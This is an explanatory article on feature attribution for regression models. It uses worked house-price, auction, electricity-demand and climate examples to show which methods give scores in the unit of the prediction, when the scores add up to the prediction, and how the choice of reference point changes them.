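# Feature attributions in the unit of the prediction

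## What does it mean for an explanation to have a unit?

Feature attribution explains one prediction of a statistical or machine-learning model by scoring how much each input contributed to it. The prediction is often a number with a unit, such as a price in dollars or a power output in kilowatts. Some attribution methods give their scores in the same unit, so a user can see, for example, that floor area added 60,000 dollars to the predicted price of a house.

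Statisticians call the prediction of numbers regression, as opposed to classification, which sorts cases into categories. A regression model is a function, usually written *f*, that takes in known facts about a case, called features, and returns a number, called the prediction. Someone chooses the general form of the function, and a computer adjusts its constants until the predictions are close to the right answers on past cases. Some models can be written on one line. A deep neural network chains together millions of small calculations, and even a person who can inspect all of them will not see why one house's predicted price is higher than another's. Attribution is mostly for models of that kind, though it is easier to learn how it works with a one-line model.

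A contribution is always relative to something. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a list of numbers, one per feature, that gives each feature's contribution to a prediction relative to a second, "baseline" input. They include the baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause have in mind how things would have gone without it. A plainer name for the baseline is the reference point, and the model's output there is the reference value.

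### One house, three contributions

Suppose a model prices houses by the formula below, with area in square metres, age in years, and distance to the city centre in kilometres.

price = 50,000 + 3,000 × area − 1,000 × age − 4,000 × distance

The reference house has 100 square metres, is 30 years old and is 5 km from the centre. Its price is 50,000 + 300,000 − 30,000 − 20,000 = 300,000 dollars. The house to be explained has 120 square metres, is 20 years old and is 8 km from the centre, so its price is 50,000 + 360,000 − 20,000 − 32,000 = 358,000 dollars. The explanation has to account for the difference of 58,000 dollars.

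The formula is a sum, so each feature's part in the gap can be calculated separately. It is the difference between the two houses' values for that feature, multiplied by the feature's coefficient, the constant in front of it in the formula.

| Feature | This house | Reference house | Difference | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 120 m² | 100 m² | +20 m² | +3,000 dollars per m² | +60,000 dollars |
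| Age | 20 years | 30 years | −10 years | −1,000 dollars per year | +10,000 dollars |
| Distance | 8 km | 5 km | +3 km | −4,000 dollars per km | −12,000 dollars |
| Total | | | | | +58,000 dollars |

The constant 50,000 is the same for both houses, so it drops out. In the first row, multiplying dollars per square metre by square metres gives dollars. Years cancel in the same way in the second row, and kilometres in the third. All three contributions are therefore in dollars, the unit of the prediction, whatever the units of the features, so it makes sense to add or compare them.

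The contribution therefore does not depend on the unit or zero point of the feature's scale. In square feet, the coefficient falls to about 279 dollars and the difference grows to about 215 square feet, but the product is still 60,000 dollars. If year of construction replaces age, this house dates from 2006 and the reference house from 1996. The coefficient becomes +1,000 dollars per year, and the contribution is still +10,000 dollars. A cruder score, the coefficient times the feature's own value, would change from −20,000 dollars to +2,006,000. Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*, gave this reason for subtracting each feature's average in their software for linear models.

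A coefficient on its own depends on the unit of its feature. Rousseeuw (2025), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, gives a formula for the horsepower of a car: 2.466 × top speed − 13.13 × length + 0.063 × displacement − 206.9. Length has by far the largest coefficient, but only because it is measured in metres. In centimetres, its coefficient would be −0.13. Rousseeuw makes features comparable by multiplying each coefficient by a difference in its feature, which gives a contribution in the unit of the prediction. This works even for features with no unit, such as fuel type. In a model of fuel consumption, going from the average weight of 1,562 kg to 2,000 kg adds about 0.005 gallons per mile, and having a petrol engine instead of a diesel adds 0.008.

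A coefficient is a sensitivity, the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes. In a linear model, the coefficient is the same for every house, while the feature's contribution is specific to one house and one comparison.

### Models that do more than add

This recipe is close to standard for linear models. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) calls the definition of attributions for them canonical. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, reach the same formula from game theory. For a linear model with independent features, their family of methods, SHAP, attributes to each feature its coefficient times its distance from its average. If the reference house above were average in all three features, SHAP would reproduce the table.

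When features interact, it becomes ambiguous how much each one contributes to a prediction. A second model multiplies floor area by a local rate in dollars per square metre. The reference house has 100 square metres at a rate of 3,000, so its predicted price is 300,000 dollars. The other house has 120 square metres at a rate of 4,000, so its predicted price is 480,000 dollars. Of the 180,000 dollar difference, the additional 20 square metres account for 60,000 at the reference house's rate and 80,000 at the other house's rate. Neither answer is wrong, so a method needs a rule for choosing between them or blending them. The discussion below focuses on three methods.

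**The Shapley value** comes from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the joint winnings of a group of players. Applied to a model, it is a feature's average effect on the output when the features switch from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, write it as

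$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *d* features and *S* is any group of features without *i*. In the simplest version, *v(S)* is the model's output when the features in *S* have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. The term in brackets is the amount feature *i* adds when it joins *S*, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* in a random order. The second house model has only two orders. Area adds 60,000 dollars if it comes first and 80,000 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 70,000, and the rate gets the remaining 110,000.

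**Integrated Gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, moves all features together. It follows the straight line from the reference point *x′* to the input *x* and keeps track of the gradient, the model's sensitivity to each feature at each point on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average sensitivity along the line, and the factor in front is the difference between input and reference. In the second house model, the sensitivity to area is the rate, which rises evenly from 3,000 to 4,000 dollars per square metre and averages 3,500. Multiplying by 20 square metres gives 70,000 dollars, the same as the Shapley value. The two methods don't agree for every model. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. With the reference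 at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first number, while the Shapley value assigns one half to each.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation**, or LRP, works only on models with a layered structure, chiefly neural networks. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output and hand the prediction back, one layer at a time, until it reaches the inputs. Each neuron *k* holds an amount of "relevance" *R<sub>k</sub>* and splits it among the neurons *j* that fed into it, in proportion to what each of them sent:

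$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{h} a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

The activation *a<sub>j</sub>* is the output of neuron *j*, and *w<sub>jk</sub>* is the weight of the connection from *j* to *k*. The first house model is a single-neuron network if its inputs are the differences 20, −10 and 3 and its output is the 58,000 dollars above the reference value. The neuron receives 60,000 from area, 10,000 from age and −12,000 from distance. Area's fraction is 60/58, and 60/58 of 58,000 is 60,000 dollars. In a deeper network, the same step applies at every layer.

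### The case for keeping the unit

Much of the early work on attribution dealt with image classifiers, where units hardly come up. Bach and colleagues wanted to know which pixels led a classifier to report a cat. The classifier outputs a real number, and anything above zero counts as "cat". Positive relevance is evidence for the cat and negative relevance is evidence against it. People usually then display the scores as colours over the picture. Nobody asks how much a relevance of 0.3 is, because they have no use for the amount.

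In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argued that people lose something valuable when they explain regression models the way they explain classifiers. A classifier may output a decision, a raw score, a probability or a distance to the decision boundary. Most of these are abstract to an end user, and so are the scores that divide them among the features. Users therefore see the scores mainly as a heatmap, a histogram or a list of the most relevant features, and benchmarks for explanation methods usually check only which features rank highest or in what order. A regression model may instead predict a price or an energy, and people already have uses for amounts of money and energy. If the scores add up to the amount they are meant to explain, a property called completeness, users can treat them as quantities.

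The contrast is slightly overstated, because a probability of default is not abstract to a lender, who acts on it much as a buyer acts on a price. Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted that completeness is clearly desirable when a network's score matters as a number and not just for picking the top label, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums. Letzgus and colleagues added a general argument about regression. They advised predicting in the original unit, or converting back to it after training, and then choosing an attribution method that satisfies completeness.

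They had two uses in mind. In pricing, if a model predicts what a complex good sells for, the attributions could put a value on each component, such as the memory in a computer. In chemistry, attributions for a molecule's predicted energy could show a chemist how much of it belongs to one bond or group of atoms, and so how stable that group is. Letzgus and colleagues also suggest that such amounts might predict how much energy passes from one part of a system to another in a reaction.

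Letzgus and colleagues' own evidence for these uses is thin. For pricing, they used an invented auction with two bidders rather than data on a real good. For chemistry, they trained a neural network to predict the energy needed to separate a molecule into single atoms, then used a version of LRP to divide that energy among atoms and bonds. Over 100 random molecules, bonds of higher order (such as double bonds compared with single ones) received more energy on average, as chemists would expect. But the chart of these averages is in arbitrary units, so it supports the ranking of the bonds without showing whether the amounts are right. A third experiment predicted age from photographs of faces. Letzgus and colleagues write that their approach can attribute a number of years to a facial feature, but they present heatmaps instead of such numbers.

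Later work has made more use of the amounts. *Peering inside the black box* (2024) studies neural networks that predict the energy of groups of atoms or molecules, and adds up LRP relevance over pairs and triples to get the energy contribution of each. *Explaining deep neural network models for electricity price forecasting with XAI* (2025) applies SHAP to the original prices instead of the normalised values, so the scores are in euros or dollars per megawatt-hour. Letzgus's doctoral thesis, *XAI for understanding deep neural networks in regression* (2024), uses attributions from models of wind turbines' power output to monitor the turbines. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, still find little guidance on reading such numbers for models of weather, climate and the rest of the Earth system, where nearly every output is a physical quantity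 with a unit.

Three questions need answers before someone can use the numbers in the house-price table. The first is which methods give scores in the unit of the prediction. The coefficients explain the first house model perfectly well, but none of them is in dollars. The second is what the amounts are measured against. Compared with a reference house of 140 square metres, the same floor area would have taken 60,000 dollars off the price. IAAO's *Measuring Impact* (2024), a slide deck on property assessment in Cook County, Illinois, calls SHAP values confusing because they require an understanding of the baseline. The third is what the amounts mean. An owner who reads "+60,000 dollars for area" may well take it as the price an extension of 20 square metres would fetch, but the table shows only how one formula got from 300,000 to 358,000.

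## Which methods give scores in the unit of the prediction?

A score gets its unit from the arithmetic that produces it. In the first house model, for example, square metres cancelled and left dollars. *Dimensional Analysis in Statistical Modelling* (Lee, Zidek and Heckman, 2020) states that two quantities can be added only if they have the same dimension, scale and unit. Scores meant to add up to a price in dollars must therefore all be in dollars.

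The gradient is the model's sensitivity at one input, so its unit is dollars per square metre for area and dollars per year for age. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's own value, a method called gradient times input, gives dollars. Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by a difference in the feature, which also gives dollars. The Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs, so it is in dollars too. LRP starts with an amount in dollars and multiplies it only by fractions, which have no unit, so its scores are also in dollars.

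The unit of a LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) score depends on how the inputs are coded. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of a case and fits a linear formula to the results, with more weight on copies that resemble the original. The scores are the coefficients of that formula. As Staniak and Biecek describe it, LIME first turns the case into ones and zeros that mark features as present or absent. These have no unit, so the coefficients are in dollars. Staniak and Biecek's variant, live, keeps the original variables, so its coefficient for area is in dollars per square metre. If the user first divides area by its standard deviation, the coefficient looks like an amount of money but is still a sensitivity, in dollars per standard deviation.

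Some scores describe a whole dataset. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases and records how much the model's error grows, so its unit is that of the loss, the measure of error. If the loss is the average squared error, the unit is squared dollars. If it is the average absolute error, the unit is dollars, but a score of 5,000 dollars means that shuffling the feature raises the average error by that much, not that the feature adds 5,000 dollars to a price. Variance-based measures divide up the variance of the predictions, so their scores are in squared dollars. The square roots of these scores are in dollars but generally don't add up to the total standard deviation. If two independent features in an additive model produce standard deviations of 30,000 and 40,000 dollars, the standard deviation of the predicted price is 50,000 dollars, not 70,000.

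A counterfactual explanation starts from a given output and describes a change in the input that would produce it. The change is in the unit of the input, for example "20 square metres more".

| Method | What it calculates | Unit for a house price | Do the scores sum to the prediction minus the reference value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope at the input | Dollars per m², dollars per year | No |
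| Gradient times input | Slope × feature value | Dollars | Only for some models, with zero as the reference point |
| Occlusion | Price change on resetting one feature | Dollars | Only if the features do not interact |
| Shapley value | Average price change over all orders | Dollars | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Average slope × difference in feature | Dollars | Yes, apart from numerical error |
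| LRP | Fractions of the output, layer by layer | Dollars | To the prediction itself, if no bias terms take a share |
| LIME, features present or absent | Coefficient of a local formula | Dollars | Not in general |
| LIME, original features | Coefficient of a local formula | Dollars per m², dollars per year | No |
| Permutation importance | Growth in error after shuffling | Unit of the loss | No |
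| Variance-based measures | Share of the variance | Squared dollars | No |
| Counterfactual | Change in input needed | m², years | No |

### The right unit and the right total

Scores in dollars can still add up to the wrong amount. The house model that multiplies floor area by a local rate is a good test. The reference house has 100 square metres at 3,000 dollars per square metre, and the other house has 120 square metres at 4,000 dollars. Their predicted prices differ by 180,000 dollars.

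| Method | Area | Local rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 80,000 | 120,000 | 200,000 |
| Insertion | 60,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 |
| Gradient times input | 480,000 | 480,000 | 960,000 |
| Shapley value | 70,000 | 110,000 | 180,000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70,000 | 110,000 | 180,000 |

Occlusion resets one feature of the second house to its reference value and records the drop in price. Insertion starts from the reference house, changes one feature to its value in the second house, and records the rise in price. The extra 20 square metres at the extra 1,000 dollars per square metre add 20,000 dollars, an amount that exists only because both features changed. Occlusion includes this amount in both features' scores, insertion includes it in neither, and the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients give half of it to each feature. Gradient times input gives each feature 120 × 4,000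 dollars, the full price of the house, so the scores add up to twice the price.

Shapley values sum exactly to *f(x)* − *f(x′)*, the prediction at the input minus the prediction at the reference point. Switching the features one at a time from their reference values to their input values changes the prediction in steps. These changes add up to *f(x)* − *f(x′)* whatever the order of switching, because the intermediate predictions cancel. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all orders, and averaging doesn't change the total.

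For Integrated Gradients, Sarpong and Commey give a short proof. Let *g(α)* be the output at a fraction *α* of the way along the line from *x′* to *x*. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the sum, over the features, of the sensitivity times the distance that feature has to travel. Integrating gives

$$f(x)-f(x')=\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha=\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i$$

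The same argument works for a curved path. The total is again exact, though the features' individual amounts may differ.

Gradient times input uses only the slope at the input, so it does not reliably give the total change in the output if the slope changes between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so the method attributes nothing to the feature, even though the output depends only on that feature. Similarly, if a wind turbine reaches its maximum output of 2,000 kilowatts at a wind speed of 12 metres per second, gradient times input attributes 0 kilowatts to the wind at 15 metres per second.

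Gradient times input is complete for some nonlinear models too, so Sarpong and Commey are slightly too strict when they write that it is complete only for linear models. Many neural networks use ReLU neurons, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If such a network has no added constants, doubling all its inputs doubles its output. The gradient is then the same all the way from zero to the input, so gradient times input sums to the prediction.

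Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) don't think a method has to be complete. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, they study methods that are complete, give unused features a score of zero, and add scores when models are added. They show that for a smooth model, the scores of any such method equal the gradient times the difference between input and reference point, plus a remainder that vanishes if the model is linear. They consider these requirements too restrictive and keep only the one about sums. In one version of their alternative, a feature's score is the model's average output with that feature fixed and the others varying. For a model of house prices, this score is in dollars, but it is an average price, and adding the average price of houses with 120 square metres to that of 20-year-old houses gives a number with no obvious use. Giving up completeness may be reasonable for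 other purposes, and there are theorems against relying on complete methods, but a user who wants to divide up an amount of money needs completeness.

### Where LRP loses part of the prediction

Neurons usually add a constant, called a bias, to what they receive from their inputs. In the first house model, the bias is the 50,000 dollars at the start of the formula. With the house's actual features as inputs, the model is a neuron that receives 360,000 dollars from area, −20,000 from age, −32,000 from distance and 50,000 from the bias, which add up to an output of 358,000 dollars.

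Letzgus and colleagues treat the bias as an additional neuron in the LRP rule. The three features together get 308,000 dollars, and the other 50,000 goes to the bias, which is not an input. In a deep network, biases can take part of the prediction at every layer, so the sum of the feature scores differs from the prediction by an amount that varies from case to case. A common variant of the rule leaves slightly more of the prediction unassigned, because it adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero.

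If the rule leaves out the bias, the scores sum to the prediction again. Area gets 360/308 of the 358,000 dollars, which is about 418,400. Age gets about −23,200 and distance about −37,200. But these scores include shares of the bias, which is the same for every house, so it seems better to report the bias separately. FullGrad, a gradient method that Sarpong and Commey describe, does something similar for neural networks. It adds the bias contributions explicitly, and its scores sum to the whole prediction.

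### Checking the total, and forcing it

Anyone can check a complete method by adding up its scores and comparing the sum with *f(x)* minus the reference value. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check for Integrated Gradients because software approximates the integral in a finite number of steps. They find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of that difference, and advise more steps if it is further off. In the area-times-rate model, their formula with 20 steps gives 181,000 dollars instead of 180,000.

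*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) measures the typical error over a whole dataset as a root mean square, which is in the unit of the output, such as dollars for a price model. The paper attributes predictions to concepts, such as the presence of wheels in a picture, instead of to raw inputs. Part of the error can come from concepts that don't capture everything the model uses. The rest comes from scores that don't add up, and it disappears if the model's output is a linear formula of the concepts plus a constant. In that case, occlusion, insertion and gradient times input all agree. Otherwise, the more sharply the output can curve, the larger the error can be.

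The check is much less informative for estimates of Shapley values. With many features there are too many orders to try, so software samples some of them. The scores from each order add up to the right total, so the check can't show whether the sample was large enough. In the area-times-rate model, a single order might give 60,000 dollars for area and 120,000 for the rate. These add up to the correct 180,000, but each is 10,000 dollars from the Shapley value. KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, fits the scores by regression and imposes the correct total as a constraint, so its scores also pass the check whatever the sample size.

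Letzgus and colleagues point out that any method becomes formally complete if the user multiplies its scores by a suitable factor, but they think the results are unlikely to be the features' true contributions. In the first house model, the coefficients are 3,000 for area, −1,000 for age and −4,000 for distance, which add up to −2,000 if one ignores their units. To reach the price gap of 58,000 dollars, the factor has to be −29. The scores are then −87,000 dollars for area, +29,000 for age and +116,000 for distance. If distance is in metres instead of kilometres, its coefficient is −4 and the factor is about +29. The scores are then about +87,200 dollars for area, −29,100 for age and −116 for distance. Both sets of scores add up to 58,000 dollars, but every feature's sign changes. The actual contributions are +60,000 dollars for area, +10,000 for age and −12,000 for distance.

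Rescaling is less absurd when the scores start out in the right unit, but it still assumes that every score is wrong by the same proportion. Letzgus and colleagues considered it as a way to make LRP explain a prediction relative to a chosen reference value. On five small datasets, they compared rescaling with two ways of changing the network so that it computed the difference between the prediction and the reference value. Both did substantially better than rescaling when judged against Shapley values.

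### Changing the currency

Converting a predicted price from dollars to euros multiplies it by an exchange rate *c*, and Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and LRP all give scores that scale by the same *c*. The Shapley formula averages differences between outputs, and each difference scales by *c*. In Integrated Gradients, every gradient does. LRP starts from *c* times the output and splits it in the same fractions. At 0.9 euros to the dollar, contributions of 60,000, 10,000 and −12,000 dollars become 54,000, 9,000 and −10,800 euros, which add up to the price gap of 52,200 euros.

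Completeness alone guarantees only that the total of the scores converts correctly when the prediction changes currency. Each score also converts correctly because these methods are linear, so multiplying the model's output by a constant multiplies each score by the same constant. A permutation importance based on squared error would instead be multiplied by the square of the exchange rate, so a rate of 0.9 would shrink it to 0.81 of its value.

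The result is useful because developers often train networks on rescaled outputs. Letzgus and colleagues, for example, scaled theirs to lie between 0 and 1. If 0 stands for 100,000 dollars and 1 for 900,000, a score of 0.075 equals 0.075 × 800,000, or 60,000 dollars. The 100,000 doesn't affect the conversion because a constant added to every output cancels when one output is subtracted from another. For the same reason, a contribution of 5 degrees Celsius to a predicted temperature is 9 degrees Fahrenheit, not 41. LRP is an exception because it divides up the prediction itself, so moving the zero changes the total it divides. The result also doesn't apply to nonlinear conversions, such as taking the logarithm of the price.

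### Celsius and kelvin

Gradient times input gives scores in the unit of the prediction, but because it uses the feature's own value, the scores depend on where the feature's scale has its zero, as with year of construction in the first house model. Suppose a model predicts a city's electricity demand on hot days as 500 + 2 × *T* megawatts, where *T* is the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 27 degrees it predicts 554 megawatts, and gradient times input attributes 2 × 27 = 54 of them to the temperature. In kelvin, the same temperature is about 300 and the slope is still 2 megawatts per degree, so the score is about 600 megawatts, more than the whole predicted demand. In Fahrenheit, the score is about 90 megawatts.

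The prediction is 554 megawatts each time, and only the zero point differs. Gradient times input compares the day with one at zero degrees, which is the freezing point in Celsius and absolute zero in kelvin. Lee and colleagues would call kelvin a ratio scale, because its zero means none of the quantity, and Celsius an interval scale, because its zero is a convention. A true zero doesn't help here, since nobody wants to compare demand with that of a city at absolute zero. It is more useful to state the reference point. Compared with a day at 20 degrees Celsius, the temperature adds 2 × 7 = 14 megawatts on any of the three scales.

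*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) makes this a formal requirement called affine scale invariance. If a user multiplies a feature by a constant and adds another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and changes the reference point and the model to match, the attributions must stay the same. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) had already proved that the methods now known as Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with a single reference point both meet this requirement. In Integrated Gradients, a change of unit cancels out as it did for area in square feet.

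The guarantee fails if the user changes the scale without converting the reference point. Many implementations use zero by default, according to Sarpong and Commey. A user who switches from Celsius to kelvin and keeps that default will also get the 600 megawatts from Integrated Gradients.

The requirement doesn't cover nonlinear recodings of a feature. The Shapley value doesn't change under these, because it uses only the model's outputs at actual and reference values, however those values are coded. Integrated Gradients can change, because it follows a straight line, and a line that is straight in one coding may be curved in another. If the area-times-rate model takes the square root of the area as its input, the local rate's contribution under Integrated Gradients falls from 110,000 dollars to about 109,850. The change is small here but can be larger if the reference point is further away.

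### A rule for sharing telephone bills

Economists needed rules of this kind before machine learning researchers did, and their shares were amounts of money from the start. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) looked for fair rates that would cover the full cost of services an organisation buys in bulk and many small users pay for. They used Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's extension of the Shapley value, and Samet and Tauman report that Cornell University adopted their solution for its internal telephone bills.

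Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, explain how these prices work. Imagine producing all goods together, in fixed proportions, from nothing up to the quantities *a* that people want. At each moment, charge each good its marginal cost, the cost of producing slightly more of it. The price of good *m* is the average of these charges:

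$$P_m=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(ta)}{\partial x_m}\,dt$$

Here *F* is the total cost as a function of the quantities. The price is an average sensitivity, and a customer's bill is the price times the quantity. This is the formula for Integrated Gradients with zero as the reference point, so the bill is an attribution.

Samet and colleagues give an example in which two depots hold 20 loads each and two destinations, A and B, need 20 each. Shipping a load from the first depot costs 10 (say, dollars) to A and 15 to B. Shipping one from the second depot costs 1,000 to A and 1,500 to B. The cheapest plan costs 20,300 dollars and supplies A entirely from the second depot. If each destination paid for its own shipments, A would pay 20,000 dollars and B only 300, although A is cheaper to reach from both depots.

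Charging the marginal cost at the final quantities, 1,000 dollars per load for A and 1,005 for B, doesn't work either, because it would bring in 40,100 dollars, nearly twice the total cost. Gradient times input has the same problem when it applies the final slope to the whole quantity. For the first half of the imagined expansion, the cheap depot can supply everyone, and the marginal costs are only 10 and 15 dollars. Averaging over both halves gives prices of 505 and 510 dollars, which bring in exactly 20,300. Samet and colleagues observe that marginal prices satisfy all their axioms except the one that requires revenue to equal cost, which is the counterpart of completeness.

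Another of their axioms requires prices to adjust when the unit of a good changes, so that a price per tonne is 1,000 times the price per kilogram and the bill stays the same. The axiom doesn't cover changes of zero point, because a quantity of zero is zero in every unit. Features such as temperature or year of construction, whose zero point depends on the scale, need the broader requirement of affine scale invariance. Sundararajan and Najmi use this requirement to turn any attribution problem into cost-sharing problems. They shift each feature so that its reference value is zero, reverse its sign if necessary so that the input is not negative, and write the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease as a feature increases, each of which can serve as a cost function.

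Uniqueness theorems from economics show that the Shapley value with a single reference point and Integrated Gradients are each the only method that meets a certain list of axioms. The lists differ in one axiom. The list for the Shapley value requires that a feature's share not fall as the feature rises, provided the model's output never falls as that feature rises. The list for Integrated Gradients instead requires that shares be proportional to the features if the output depends only on their sum and the reference point is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference with the cube of *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, which is 216 when the features are 5 and 1. Integrated Gradients splits this into 180 and 36, in proportion to the features, and the Shapley value splits it into 170 and 46. If the output were in dollars, both splits would be in dollars, add up to 216 and remain valid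 after a change of scale, so the unit is no basis for choosing between them.

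## Compared with what? How the reference value changes the amounts

Letzgus and colleagues use an auction to show how much the attributed amounts depend on the reference value. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900 dollars for an item, and the higher bid sets the price. The model therefore outputs the maximum of the two bids, which is 1,100 dollars.

With a reference value of 0, the comparison is with an auction in which nobody bids. If the first bidder joins first, the price rises by 1,100 dollars, and the second bidder then adds nothing. If the second bidder joins first, the price rises by 900 dollars, and the first bidder then adds the remaining 200. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 650 dollars for the first bidder and 450 for the second.

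Now suppose the seller sets a base price of 1,000 dollars and will keep the item if nobody offers more. The seller wants to know who is responsible for the 100 dollars above the base price. The function for that amount is max(0, *f* − 1,000), where *f* is the selling price. It equals 100 if the first bidder takes part and 0 otherwise, so the Shapley values are 100 for the first bidder and 0 for the second.

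Both answers are correct. A seller who would otherwise earn nothing can credit the second bidder, who would have paid 900 dollars if the first had not bid. A seller who won't accept less than 1,000 dollars gains nothing from that bid. Scaling 650 and 450 down to add up to 100 doesn't turn the first answer into the second. It gives about 59 and 41, and a seller with the 1,000-dollar minimum who relied on those numbers might advertise the next auction to people like the second bidder.

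The reference value doesn't fully determine the amounts. Integrated Gradients assigns the first bidder all $1,100 because the first bid is higher all along the straight line from bids of $0 and $0 to bids of $1,100 and $900.

Letzgus and colleagues point out that many functions cross 1,000 at the same price, so a classifier that only decides whether the price exceeds 1,000 does not determine the amounts in an explanation. One such function is the squared price divided by 1,000. For a price of 1,100 it equals 1,210, so an explanation would divide up 210 dollars, although the seller gained only 100.

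### One reference value, many reference points

If someone asks why a house costs 358,000 dollars and not 300,000, their reference value is 300,000 dollars. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients also need a reference point, and many different houses cost 300,000 dollars. In the first house model, the reference house is one of them. Another is a 20-year-old house with 110 square metres, 15 km from the centre.

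| Feature | House to be explained | Compared with 100 m², 30 years, 5 km | Compared with 110 m², 20 years, 15 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 120 m² | +60,000 dollars | +30,000 dollars |
| Age | 20 years | +10,000 dollars | 0 dollars |
| Distance | 8 km | −12,000 dollars | +28,000 dollars |
| Total | | +58,000 dollars | +58,000 dollars |

The distance lowers the price by 12,000 dollars in one comparison and raises it by 28,000 in the other. Because the model is linear, this difference comes from the reference value, not from interactions or the attribution method. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, stress that even a plain weighted sum has no single attribution until someone chooses a reference point.

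*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) notes that even in a single neuron with two or more continuous inputs, infinitely many combinations of input values give the same output. When a decision maker acts differently above and below some output, the paper treats that output as the neutral reference value and proposes a way to pick one of the combinations that produce it. This is more useful to a lender with a fixed cut-off than to a house buyer.

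The auction has the same problem. The item also sells for 1,000 dollars if the second bidder offers 1,000 and the first offers nothing. With those bids as the reference point, the Shapley values are 150 and −50, although the reference value is still 1,000 and the total is still 100. Letzgus and colleagues warn that using a single reference point can bias the explanation. Averaging the explanations over many points reduces the bias but takes much more computation, and someone still has to choose each point's weight.

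### Zero, the average, or a case someone chose

Mamalakis and colleagues compared several reference points on a single prediction. They trained a small neural network on climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. The network takes a map of one year's surface temperatures and predicts the global mean temperature averaged over all the simulations. Averaging removes most of the natural variation between them. The network predicted 15.4 °C for one simulated map of 2022, and the researchers explained this prediction four times.

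| Reference point | Network's output there | Amount to explain | Where the contributions are largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average map of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Land and mid-latitude oceans, including the Himalayas and the northern Pacific |
| Map of 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | The northern Pacific and the Southern Ocean |
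| Average map of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Most of the globe, especially the Himalayas, eastern Asia and North America |

The Himalayas matter a great deal for the difference between 2022 and the nineteenth century, but not for the difference between 2022 and a frozen planet. The reverse is true for much of the deep tropics. Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, an approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same reference point, so the differences between the rows come from the reference point, not the method. A researcher who used zero as the reference for one method and the 1850–1880 map for the other could easily have concluded that the methods disagree.

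Zero is a common default, but here it yields the least interesting explanation, that the Earth is warmer than 0 °C because of the heat in the tropics and subtropics. Climate scientists already know this. Also, no map in the training or test data was zero everywhere. Some quantities, such as density and permeability, can't physically be zero, so *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which estimates Shapley values for networks that predict physical fields, recommends the mean for them. In two of its test problems, the explanations were about equally faithful with zero and with the mean. But each was judged against its own reference, so the amounts could still have differed.

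Many developers standardise their inputs by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. An input of zero then represents the average case, even if nobody chose the average as the reference. As Higgs and colleagues point out, the implicit reference of gradient times input therefore depends on preprocessing.

The average is easier to explain to users. *Transferable XAI* (2026) re-centres its linear explanations on the mean because lay users find a constant term confusing, and calling it the output at zero explains little when zero is meaningless. But an average case may not exist. No real home is the average of a flat and a detached house, and Higgs and colleagues warn that the mean state of a weather system may never occur. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) goes further and holds that data in tables rarely have a neutral reference point.

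Someone who uses the average as the reference value also has to say whether they mean the average price or the price of the average house. In the model that multiplies area by a local rate, the two houses cost 390,000 dollars on average, but a house with their average area and average rate would cost 110 × 3,500, or 385,000 dollars. SHAP software that averages over a set of background cases uses the average price, while Integrated Gradients starting from the average house uses the price of that house. The two methods' attributions for the same prediction therefore add up to totals that differ by 5,000 dollars.

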